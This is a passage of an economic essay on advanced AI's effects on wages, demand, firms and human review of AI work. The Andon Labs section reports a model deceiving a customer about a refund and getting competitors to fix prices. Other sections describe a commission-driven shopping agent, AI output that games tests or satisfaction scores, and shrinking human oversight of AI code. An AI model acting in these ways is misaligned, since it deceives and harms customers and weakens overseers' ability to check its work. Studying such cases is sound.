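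*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes four scenarios that Korinek and Suh simulated. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of tasks in each period, and wages grow about as fast as they did in rich countries over the past century. Two others reach full automation, one within 20 years and one within five. Output grows up to ten times faster than in the first scenario, but wages collapse. In the 20-year case, wages grow at first and collapse before full automation. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves some tasks that are much harder to automate. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

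These simulations show what follows from assumptions about the pace of automation, and the 5-to-20-year range came from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. In extensions of the model, scarce minerals or land worsen the outlook for wages, while automated research improves it by raising the returns to both labor and capital. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of top workers may earn more and more while most people's work loses its value.

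### Work that stays human

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if human work has no maximum complexity and enough of it still cannot be automated. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI that remains a tool. As AI becomes abundant while human thought stays scarce, AI's share of income falls toward zero. They expect labor's share of income to fall steeply only after AI can do every essential task.

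People may also want other people to do certain jobs. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet fans still pay to watch humans play. Korinek and Suh call work that society keeps for people "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples. Suppose machines could do everything in the example above, but people kept 40% of the tasks. With K at 300, the wage would be about 2 instead of 1, and the economy would lose 11% of its output. With K at 900, the wage would be 4, but the economy would lose half its output.

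Keeping these jobs would therefore become more expensive as machines became more plentiful. A law reserving work for people would last only as long as they had the political power to defend it. A preference for human nurses or musicians needs no law, but it supports wages only if the people who hold it have money to spend. Human work might then depend largely on the tastes of people who own capital.

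### Gradual and sudden job losses

The task model leaves out how people and machines work together in firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) address this in *Organizing Intelligence* by separating competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts). Higher competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the gains from dividing up the work.

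Their example has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly and two coordinators who are weak at both but help others cooperate. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8 and a balanced team of the two has 5, so human teams can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. When an AI about as capable as the average person arrives, all fourteen people keep their jobs. But firms can copy the AI as often as they like, which pushes down the price of what everyone produces. Coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Workers also end up worse off without losing their jobs in Leduc and Liu's model of automation and bargaining.

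Further progress can displace people gradually or all at once. If people and AI are most productive in mixed firms, each firm replaces its workers little by little. In one case, the number of employed coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the AI's skills improve from 3 to about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) If people and AI are more productive apart, they work in separate firms, and all the human-only firms can disappear at once. In another case, all twelve coders and writers have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, and then none do.

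With one type of worker, human-only firms survive as long as

output per person / lowest wage people will accept > output per AI copy / cost of a copy.

Suppose a person produces 10 and will not work for less than 1, while an AI copy costs 1. If the copy produces 4, competition sets the human wage at 2.5. If it produces 8, the wage is 1.25. At 9.9, the wage is 1.01 and everyone still has a job. At 10.1, the wage would fall below 1, so nobody would work. Employment figures would not show this coming, but falling wages would.

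Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that these are not forecasts. Real workers differ in the wages they will accept, and contracts and regulation slow change, so the losses would probably be less abrupt. AI agents also still coordinate poorly. In research the paper cites, doubling the number of agents raised output by only about 40% to 60%, though this excludes the value of finishing sooner. Freelancers, who have no team to make them more productive, may be the most exposed. The number of jobs and workers' earnings on online freelance platforms fell after generative AI arrived.

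### What workers can withhold

Workers can limit automation by striking while their employer still needs them. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years and later a contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract stops studios from requiring writers to use AI.

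In January 1986, about 6,000 British newspaper printers went on strike at Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. They struck too late, because Murdoch had already equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists could type their articles straight into computers and members of another union could run the presses. The papers kept appearing, and the strike collapsed after a year. A contract signed before the employer has a substitute for the workers can protect them afterward, but only until the employer can renegotiate it.

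Workers can also withhold know-how. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, complained in 1911 that workers together knew far more about their trades than their managers did. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge and turn it into rules. AI can also collect workers' knowledge. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Novices gained the most and the best agents very little, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents knew. The company still needed agents, but its most skilled ones became easier to replace.

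Finally, workers can refuse to keep their employer's secrets. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than either the companies' auditors or the main financial regulator did. A company with few employees would have fewer potential witnesses. Developers could design AI systems to report crimes, but a company could choose systems that did not.

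### Whether the need for workers built the schools

The intelligence curse argument rests on the assumption that powerful people invest in others because they need productive workers. The spread of schooling is the main historical test of that assumption. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that early factories needed little skill, but later machines were worth more when educated workers ran them. A factory owner who paid to educate a child might lose her to a competitor, so owners had reason to support schools that everyone paid for through taxes.

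As evidence, Galor and Moav examined votes in the British Parliament on the Education Act of 1902, which expanded public secondary schooling. Members from areas with more workers in skilled industries were more likely to support it. The votes are an imperfect measure of what employers wanted, because the act also gave local tax money to church schools, which caused a bitter religious dispute. In *Inequality in Landownership* (2009), Galor, Moav and Vollrath found that American states where a few people owned much of the land spent less on schools. That fits the theory, since farm owners had less use for educated workers and some reason to fear that education would help workers leave.

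The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks rulers often had a different motive. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), covering 109 countries over 200 years, she found that state-controlled primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to primary school. Democratization had little or no effect on enrollment overall. Voters' demands therefore cannot explain how most mass schooling began, though employers' demands still might.

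*Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that governments built schools to prevent rebellion. In Europe and Latin America, primary schooling expanded after civil wars. After a civil war in 1859, Chile's government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, to teach obedience and respect for authority. Demand for skills would not obviously explain why the government favored those provinces.

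The two explanations may apply to different schools. Paglayan's evidence mostly concerns primary schools, many of which opened before industry needed educated workers, while Galor and Moav's best evidence concerns secondary education in an industrial country. Together, the explanations suggest that automation would remove one reason to educate people but leave others. A government that feared its people might keep the schools open even if it had no use for their work. But it would have little reason to teach skills that made people harder to control, and better surveillance might make even lessons in obedience unnecessary.

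### Cutting back on skills before machines arrive

People, firms and governments can stop investing in skills they expect to lose value. This is called anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training a new employee costs a firm $50,000 and earns it an extra $10,000 a year, so the firm needs five years to recover its money. If it expects a machine to take over the work in three years, it will not train her, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. A shortage of skilled workers may follow, giving firms another reason to automate. Schooling depends on even longer forecasts, since a child who started school in 2026 may not look for a full-time job until the 2040s.

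There is some evidence that firms are training fewer beginners. In studies reviewed by Imas and colleagues, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7% to 19% as firms hired fewer people, and starting wages fell by 4.2%. Employment and pay for senior workers held steady or rose. Startups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than similar firms, and entry-level workers made up a smaller share of their staff. But firms may have hired fewer beginners because AI could already do their work, rather than because of a forecast. This would still reduce the number of experienced workers later.

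Students may also be responding to the prospect of automation. In a Computing Research Association survey, most of the university departments that replied reported lower undergraduate enrollment in computing in fall 2025. Layoffs at technology companies alone could explain the decline, and students who avoid computing may study something else. *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2023) found that industrial robots increased college enrollment in the American areas most exposed to them. Those students could still train for jobs that robots could not do. People have much less reason to retrain if they expect AI to take over the next job too.

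### Jobs and pay in late 2026

The labor share in American businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had been 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income across the whole economy in the same quarter, by a Commerce Department measure reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

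AI cannot have caused most of this decline, which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). But the past year resembles the task model's middle stage, in which workers gain more slowly than output. Output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation. Average hourly earnings, a narrower measure, look less favorable. They rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

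Unemployment was only 4.0% in November, down from 4.1% in October, partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, and the average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. But employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, so they evidently still needed workers.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies do not refill when someone leaves, but it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

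AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, more than the number of layoffs. These jobs will disappear when construction ends, and a customer service agent who loses her job cannot easily become an electrician. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that people who lose jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and older fare worst.

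Low unemployment may be hiding some of the decline in employers' need for workers. Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have usually waited for recessions to lay off workers because of automation. If they do so again, many workers may not learn that their employers no longer need them until the next recession, when jobs are scarce and a threat to strike or quit is least effective.

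## Whether firms need human customers

A common objection to forecasts of mass automation is that firms cannot replace everyone, because nobody would be left to buy their products. Workers spend most of their wages, and firms use the money from those sales to pay wages again. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP). Falling wages would therefore hurt firms as well as workers, unless somebody else spent the money.

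Rich households already do much of the spending, though economists disagree about how much. Horwich (2026) reports in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that the analysis firm Moody's attributes more than 45% of American consumer spending to the tenth of households with the highest incomes. The official household survey puts their share at 23%, and an experimental official series at 25.7%. Moody's subtracts estimated savings from income and counts the rest as spending, a method critics consider unreliable, while surveys probably miss many billionaires.

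Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, is more confident that high earners' share of consumer spending is rising than he is about its level, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). His figures in Fortune (2026) show that spending by the top fifth grew by 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while everyone else's did not grow. The experimental official series, however, shows almost no change in high earners' share since 2000. If Zandi is right, most people are losing influence over what firms produce even though total sales are growing.

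Automation could reduce sales enough to cause a slump. Whether an economy could keep growing with hardly any human customers is a separate question, and the answer is less reassuring to people who expect to lose their jobs.

### When every firm cuts its wage bill

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms may automate more than is good for them, even if they all see the danger. In a simplified version of its model, ten firms share a market equally. Each can save $30,000 by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The worker finds no other job, so the industry loses the $40,000 a year she used to spend on its products. Her employer loses only a tenth of that, $4,000, and the other nine firms lose the rest.

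| Change in one firm's profit | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its worker | $0 | −$36,000 |
| It replaces its worker | +$26,000 | −$10,000 |

Each firm is $26,000 better off replacing its worker than keeping them, whatever the other firms do. But if all ten replace their workers, each ends up $10,000 worse off than before. A promise not to automate would not help, because every firm would gain by breaking it. Competition makes the problem worse, since a monopolist would bear the whole $40,000 in lost sales if it replaced the worker, and so would keep them. A tax on profits would shrink the $26,000 advantage without removing it, and a basic income would leave it unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that rivals lose, which is $36,000 here.

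The firms lose as a group in this example only because replacing a worker with AI saves less than the worker used to spend. If AI cost $5,000, each firm would save $45,000 and lose $40,000, so all ten would be better off, though the workers would still lose their pay. Firms can also automate too much, to a lesser degree, when some tasks are harder to automate than others. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Firms in a very competitive industry then automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profit.

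A larger weakness of the model is that its basic version assumes none of the worker's $50,000 returns to the industry as sales once it goes to the AI supplier and the firm's owners instead. That may be nearly true of one industry, but in a whole economy the supplier buys chips and electricity, and the owners spend or invest their profits. If owners spend some of their profits in the industry, the gap between what firms do and what would serve them best narrows but usually does not close. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs.

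Even if they are right, the need for customers gives workers little bargaining power. Firms as a group need the wages that customers spend, but no single firm gains by paying those wages.

### Whether spending would collapse

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional account of an economy in which AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. By June 2028 in the story, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38%, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*. Actual share prices dipped the week the story came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible.

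The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that automation makes goods cheaper, so people can buy more, and that higher profits can pay for investment. It also pointed out that output cannot rise while total demand collapses, since national accounts match everything produced to somebody's spending. That is true by definition, but output and demand could still fall together. Citadel's better argument is that a lasting collapse would require several unlikely things at once: machines replacing nearly all workers, owners finding little worth investing in, and governments doing nothing. Citadel also argued that rapid automation would make computing more expensive, until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks.

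In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas worked out what conditions would make an economy collapse. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. If machines take over all the work, the workers can buy nothing, and the owners buy only 200 of the 10,000 items the machines could supply.

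He then gives a numerical example, in which an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend only 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, plus a fixed 38 that does not depend on income, so

output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then reduces the labor share to 5%, so people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar of income. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending to 40, but output still falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

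This version leaves out investment, so whatever owners save disappears from demand. With these numbers, output would shrink if the labor share merely fell below 57%. The labor share in American businesses has fallen much further than that since 1960, yet the economy has grown enormously. When Imas adds investment, investment has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump. He considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in.

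He nevertheless doubts that advanced AI would shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably respond. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the economy would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also declined to invest. Patel thought it would be "crazy" for nobody to want more data centers in a world with such powerful AI.

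Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, take the risk of a slump more seriously. In their model, firms that expect weak sales have less reason to invest. In their example, machines' share of tasks rises from 40% to 43%, which would allow the economy to produce 10% more. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, output falls by about 7% and workers' total income by about 12%. If the bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by 10%, and workers eventually earn more than before despite receiving a smaller share of income.

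Central banks may find it difficult to maintain full employment. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise faster than wages. Later, demand may be so weak that central banks would need interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, though governments would lose part of their largest source of revenue. Their figures are illustrative, and they do not predict a slump.

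A long slump therefore looks avoidable, but avoiding one would not necessarily make people important as customers again. Investment also counts as demand, and firms can invest in machines that make more machines.

### Growth without human consumers

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann developed a model of economic growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the economy in this model as a closed system, in which producers can make goods only from other goods in the system. The aim is to find the largest number ρ such that the economy can produce at least ρ times as much of every good as it uses up. The economy can grow indefinitely if ρ is above 1 and shrinks if ρ is below 1.

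Suppose a robot factory and a power company use only robots and energy, and both goods last a year.

| Producer | Robots used | Energy used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | 100 | 200 | 240 robots |
| Power company | 100 | 100 | 360 units of energy |

Together, the factory and the power company use 200 robots and 300 units of energy, and produce 240 robots and 360 units of energy. Both goods grow by 20% a year, so ρ is 1.2. If a robot sells for $2 and a unit of energy for $1, the factory spends $400 and earns $480, while the power company spends $300 and earns $360. Both make a 20% profit without any human customers. If people took 40 robots and 60 units of energy every year, growth would stop.

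The example shows only that such an economy is possible in theory. Machines would have to do all the work, including mining and repairs, and land and raw materials would have to remain plentiful. The owners would also have to reinvest all their profits.

Even if owners eventually want to take something out of their growing businesses, those who plan to consume a great deal in the distant future may do best to consume little until then. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* cites "turnpike theorems," which show that the growth paths that are best for consumers largely overlap with the fastest ones. The theorems are named after turnpikes because a detour to the fastest road can be worthwhile on a long trip.

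Some owners may also want wealth for its own sake. Fornaro and Wolf assume that rich households do, because this fits how the richest 1% of Americans save. Patel cites Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out far more of its profits for him to spend but prefers that it build data centers.

The economist Phil Trammell, whom Patel interviewed together with Imas, argued that such people will end up with most of the wealth. Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn 20% a year. One spends half of her gains, so her wealth grows by 10% a year, and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years, the second owns 85% of their combined wealth. Imas replied that returns may fall as capital accumulates, which would give owners more reason to spend rather than invest.

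An owner who wants to build rockets or explore space is still a human customer, however unusual. If such owners were the only customers, the economy would still serve human preferences, but only those of a few people. It would stop serving human preferences altogether only if AI systems owned or controlled the capital and used it for their own ends.

Growiec and colleagues describe a long-run dual economy of people and AI, in which AI can do every essential task. The human share shrinks toward zero because AI can multiply much faster than human brains. For example, if the human part starts at 99% of the total and grows by 2% a year while the AI part grows by 20%, the AI part overtakes it after 29 years, even though the human part has grown by nearly 80%. After 60 years, the human part is less than 1% of the total.

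People in this economy could be richer than ever, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But trade between the human and machine parts could be one-sided. Patel points out that people will want goods from the machine economy, but the machine economy has no demand for coffee made by a human barista. To keep buying, people would need to own some of the machines or receive some of the income from them.

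### Competition for chips

AI data centers already compete for memory chips with people who buy phones and personal computers. When data centers order more chips than manufacturers can quickly supply, the price rises for everyone. If a memory shortage added $20 to the price of every phone, a $100 phone would cost 20% more and a $1,000 phone only 2% more, so people who can afford only a cheap phone would lose the most. Demand from AI has also kept processors expensive. Patel says that an H100, a chip used to run AI models, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though much better chips now exist. Citadel Securities reported in February 2026 that the prices of commodities linked to AI had risen by 65% since January 2023.

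In absolute disempowerment, AI would outbid people for land and energy in a similar way. But the data centers that buy these chips depend on human customers. They sell AI to people and to companies that mostly serve people, and their investors are counting on those sales to grow. Citadel estimated in February 2026 that investment in AI was about 2% of American GDP, far less than consumer spending. Manufacturers can also respond to high chip prices by building more factories, but the supply of land is nearly fixed.

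A long fall in consumption as a share of GDP, while investment in machines kept rising, would be better evidence of an economy without human customers. Another sign would be AI companies that earned most of their money from one another, with few sales to people anywhere along the supply chain.

### When software does the shopping

People can keep their money and still make fewer of the decisions about how to spend it. Recommendation software already influences what they buy, and an AI agent can also choose a product and pay for it through accounts its user has connected.

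Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy her running shoes for less than $100. The shoe companies still need her money, and she has set the goal and the budget. But the agent chooses which shops to search, how to weigh comfort against durability and when to stop looking. These choices depend partly on what it has learned about her and partly on how its developer trained it. Kulveit and colleagues note that people still make most of the decisions that guide the economy, often without meaning to influence it. If people delegated more of these decisions to agents, firms would have less reason to learn what customers like and more reason to learn what agents select.

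An agent could also make her a more powerful customer. It could compare hundreds of offers, read the small print and switch suppliers whenever a better deal appeared, which would improve her fallback in the bargaining formula. If she wanted to boycott a company, the agent could apply the boycott to every purchase.

Whether a shopping agent serves its user depends largely on how its developer makes money. Suppose two pairs of shoes cost $80 each. The user would value the first pair at $100 and the second at $95, but the seller of the second pair pays the developer a $3 commission. An agent designed to earn commissions would choose the second pair. The user would be $5 worse off and might never learn that the first pair existed.

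A developer whose agents shopped for millions of people could also demand discounts from sellers, as a supermarket chain does. It would have to pass the discounts on if its users could easily switch to another agent. If switching meant losing years of stored preferences and connected accounts, the developer could keep more of the discounts for itself.

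## Who makes the decisions inside firms

People who let an AI agent shop for them give up some of their decisions as customers. Firms are also delegating decisions to AI, including some that managers and skilled staff used to make.

Firms have needed human judgment partly because the knowledge a business runs on is spread across its employees. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about whole economies in 1945. A warehouse manager may know that one supplier always delivers late on Fridays, though nobody has written it down. Firms also cannot write down everything they want. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that a manager may recognize good work and still be unable to define it in a contract. And when a decision harms somebody, courts and regulators look for a person or company to hold liable.

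Employees with discretion can use it for purposes the owners never set, as government officials can. A loan officer may give a recently widowed customer another month to pay. In 1987 the drug company Merck began giving away ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness, because its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, wanted it to reach patients who could not pay. Other managers have approved things they knew were harmful. But a firm that relies on thousands of people has some reason to avoid decisions that too many of them would refuse to carry out.

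### From advice to automatic decisions

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system to handle claims for water damage. At first the system only advises. A claims manager reads each file, looks at the recommendation and decides. Then the company has the system decide and asks her to approve the result. She gets through 100 claims a day instead of 20, but she now reads the system's summary of each file instead of the file itself. She overrules the system about once in a hundred claims, and approval becomes routine. Eventually the company stops asking her about claims under $5,000, and later about any claim the system classes as ordinary.

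Each step makes the next one look reasonable. Her record of agreement isn't good evidence that her approval adds nothing, because she would have the same record if she had stopped paying attention. The company could test whether she is paying attention by putting deliberate mistakes in her queue and counting how many she catches.

An employee's scruples may stop affecting a firm's decisions before her job disappears. If she reads a customer's whole file, she can notice a reason to be lenient, but once she sees only summaries from an automated system, the system has already selected the facts she will consider.

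### When review stops paying for itself

Let p be the chance that the AI gets a decision wrong, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L what an uncaught error costs the firm, and r the cost of reviewing one decision. Review saves the firm money if

p × c × L > r.

Suppose a review costs the insurer $5 and an uncaught error costs it $500.

| Case | AI error rate | Errors caught | Value of one review | Insurer's choice | Uncaught errors per 100,000 claims |
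|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2% | 75% | $7.50 | Review | 500 |
| Same system, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 40% | $4.00 | No review | 2,000 |
| Better system | 1% | 75% | $3.75 | No review | 1,000 |

The better system makes half as many mistakes as the first, but twice as many mistakes reach customers because the insurer no longer pays anyone to look for them. Routine approval also weakens the case for keeping human review, since a reviewer who catches few errors is not worth what she is paid.

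The insurer may also ignore harm to its customers. Suppose each error costs the customer another $300 that he never recovers. A review of the better system's work then prevents $6 of harm on average, more than the $5 the review costs. The insurer still stops reviewing, because it saves only $3.75 itself. A law that made it compensate customers in full would give it a reason to keep reviewing.

Competition can push a firm to drop review sooner. If a rival settles claims in seconds and the insurer's delays cost it $3 per claim in lost customers, each review effectively costs $8, and even the first system's errors no longer justify one. Competition has the opposite effect when customers can spot mistakes and leave because of them, which raises L. But customers may never learn that their insurer was wrong to reject a claim.

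The calculation counts only what the firm considers an error, so it gives no value to a reviewer who refuses to do something profitable and legal because she thinks it is cruel. If the AI never made a mistake by the firm's standards, review would be worth nothing to the firm, and nobody would be left to object.

### When checking is scarcer than doing

Catalini and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole economy. For each task, they compare the cost of having AI do the work with the cost of having a person verify it. Computing power and accumulated data keep reducing the cost of automation. The cost of verification is

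w × t / S,

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show up, and S is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether a program runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a startup was a good bet. Experts can often spot trouble early, but they also charge more, so their reviews may not be any cheaper.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and it has a person check the result when the check fits its budget. If automation is cheap and checking is expensive, it has a reason to use the AI unchecked. In the model, only checked AI work adds to useful output. Unchecked work wastes resources or does damage equal to

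X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A,

where A is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people can check, and τ measures how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. The figures below are illustrative and treat a unit of work as a unit of output.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share checked | 40% | 20% |
| τ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Checked work | 400 | 1,000 |
| Waste and damage | 60 | 800 |
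| Checked work minus waste and damage | 340 | 200 |

AI does five times as much work, but its net value falls by about 40%. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme version of this a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output soars while people get little real use from it. Their examples include code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, and an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers.

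The share of AI work that people check will probably fall unless somebody acts. Firms that automate junior jobs stop producing experienced reviewers, and experts who correct an AI create the data that trains their replacement. Firms will also be tempted to have AI check AI, which is cheap but can give false confidence. If an AI makes errors in 2% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of them, errors remain in 0.2% of cases. If the checker has similar training and misses 60%, errors remain in 1.2% of cases.

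The paper describes three forces that could prevent a hollow economy. Better monitoring tools could summarize an AI agent's actions so that an expert can check them quickly. Simulated practice could give beginners the experience they used to gain in junior jobs. Developers could design AI that defaults to cautious behavior when nobody can check it. Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their unchecked systems cause.

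The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that unchecked work is useless even when it is correct. If correct unchecked work counted in full, the net value in the example would rise from 880 to 3,400 instead of falling. The assumption makes more sense for a bridge design, which nobody should use unchecked, than for a routine email. The model is therefore more convincing about the danger in work whose mistakes take years to appear than about the economy as a whole.

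### How much people still decide

The best evidence on how much people still review AI's work comes from software, because programmers' tools record who wrote and approved each change. AI writes 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has published more detailed figures. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that AI was the main author of 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026. Only 11.9% of changes were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite parts of the code. People were therefore usually involved, but the figures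 don't measure how much they decided, because a change would count toward the 88.1% whether someone typed three short instructions or redesigned the whole program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from proposing 21 code changes a month to proposing 44. The total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

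| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more changes than before, but on a smaller share of them. The company judged success by the number of completed changes per engineer, which does not show how many changes people reviewed or commented on.

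The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterward, which is some evidence that the automated reviewers were adequate. But He and colleagues point out that reversals are a short-term measure that misses many defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also chose a company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may be moving more slowly.

Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators," the review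 rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that reviewers have become a bottleneck at Google as well. If writing a change and reviewing it each take an hour, a machine that writes instantly can only halve the total time. Further gains must come from faster review or less of it, so the pressure to drop review grows as AI improves. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that Google will never fully give up human oversight (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), but a company could keep that promise with very few reviewers.

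### Shops run by AI

A few trials have put AI in charge of a small business. In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let employees talk it into discounts.

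Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but the shop still relied on the people around it for some of its judgment. The models were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trade in onion futures.

Andon Labs also runs simulated vending businesses. In a test published in February 2026, it told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model earned more than any earlier model, partly by promising a customer a refund that it never sent. In a version with competitors, it also persuaded them to fix prices. The model may have realized that the business was not real. Still, a human manager who wanted to fix prices would risk prison and might need colleagues to go along.

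These models are already out of date, so the early losses are weak evidence of whether AI can run a shop now. The simulation result is a more lasting concern, because the model got better at making money but no more scrupulous about how it did so.

### What company law requires

Company law still puts people at the top of a firm. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). They can delegate daily business but must make a good-faith effort to oversee it. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because he alleged that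 the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

These rules require less human involvement than they seem to. A Delaware board can consist of one person, and courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the law does not require them to consider anyone else's values. One director who properly supervised an otherwise automated company might satisfy all these requirements.

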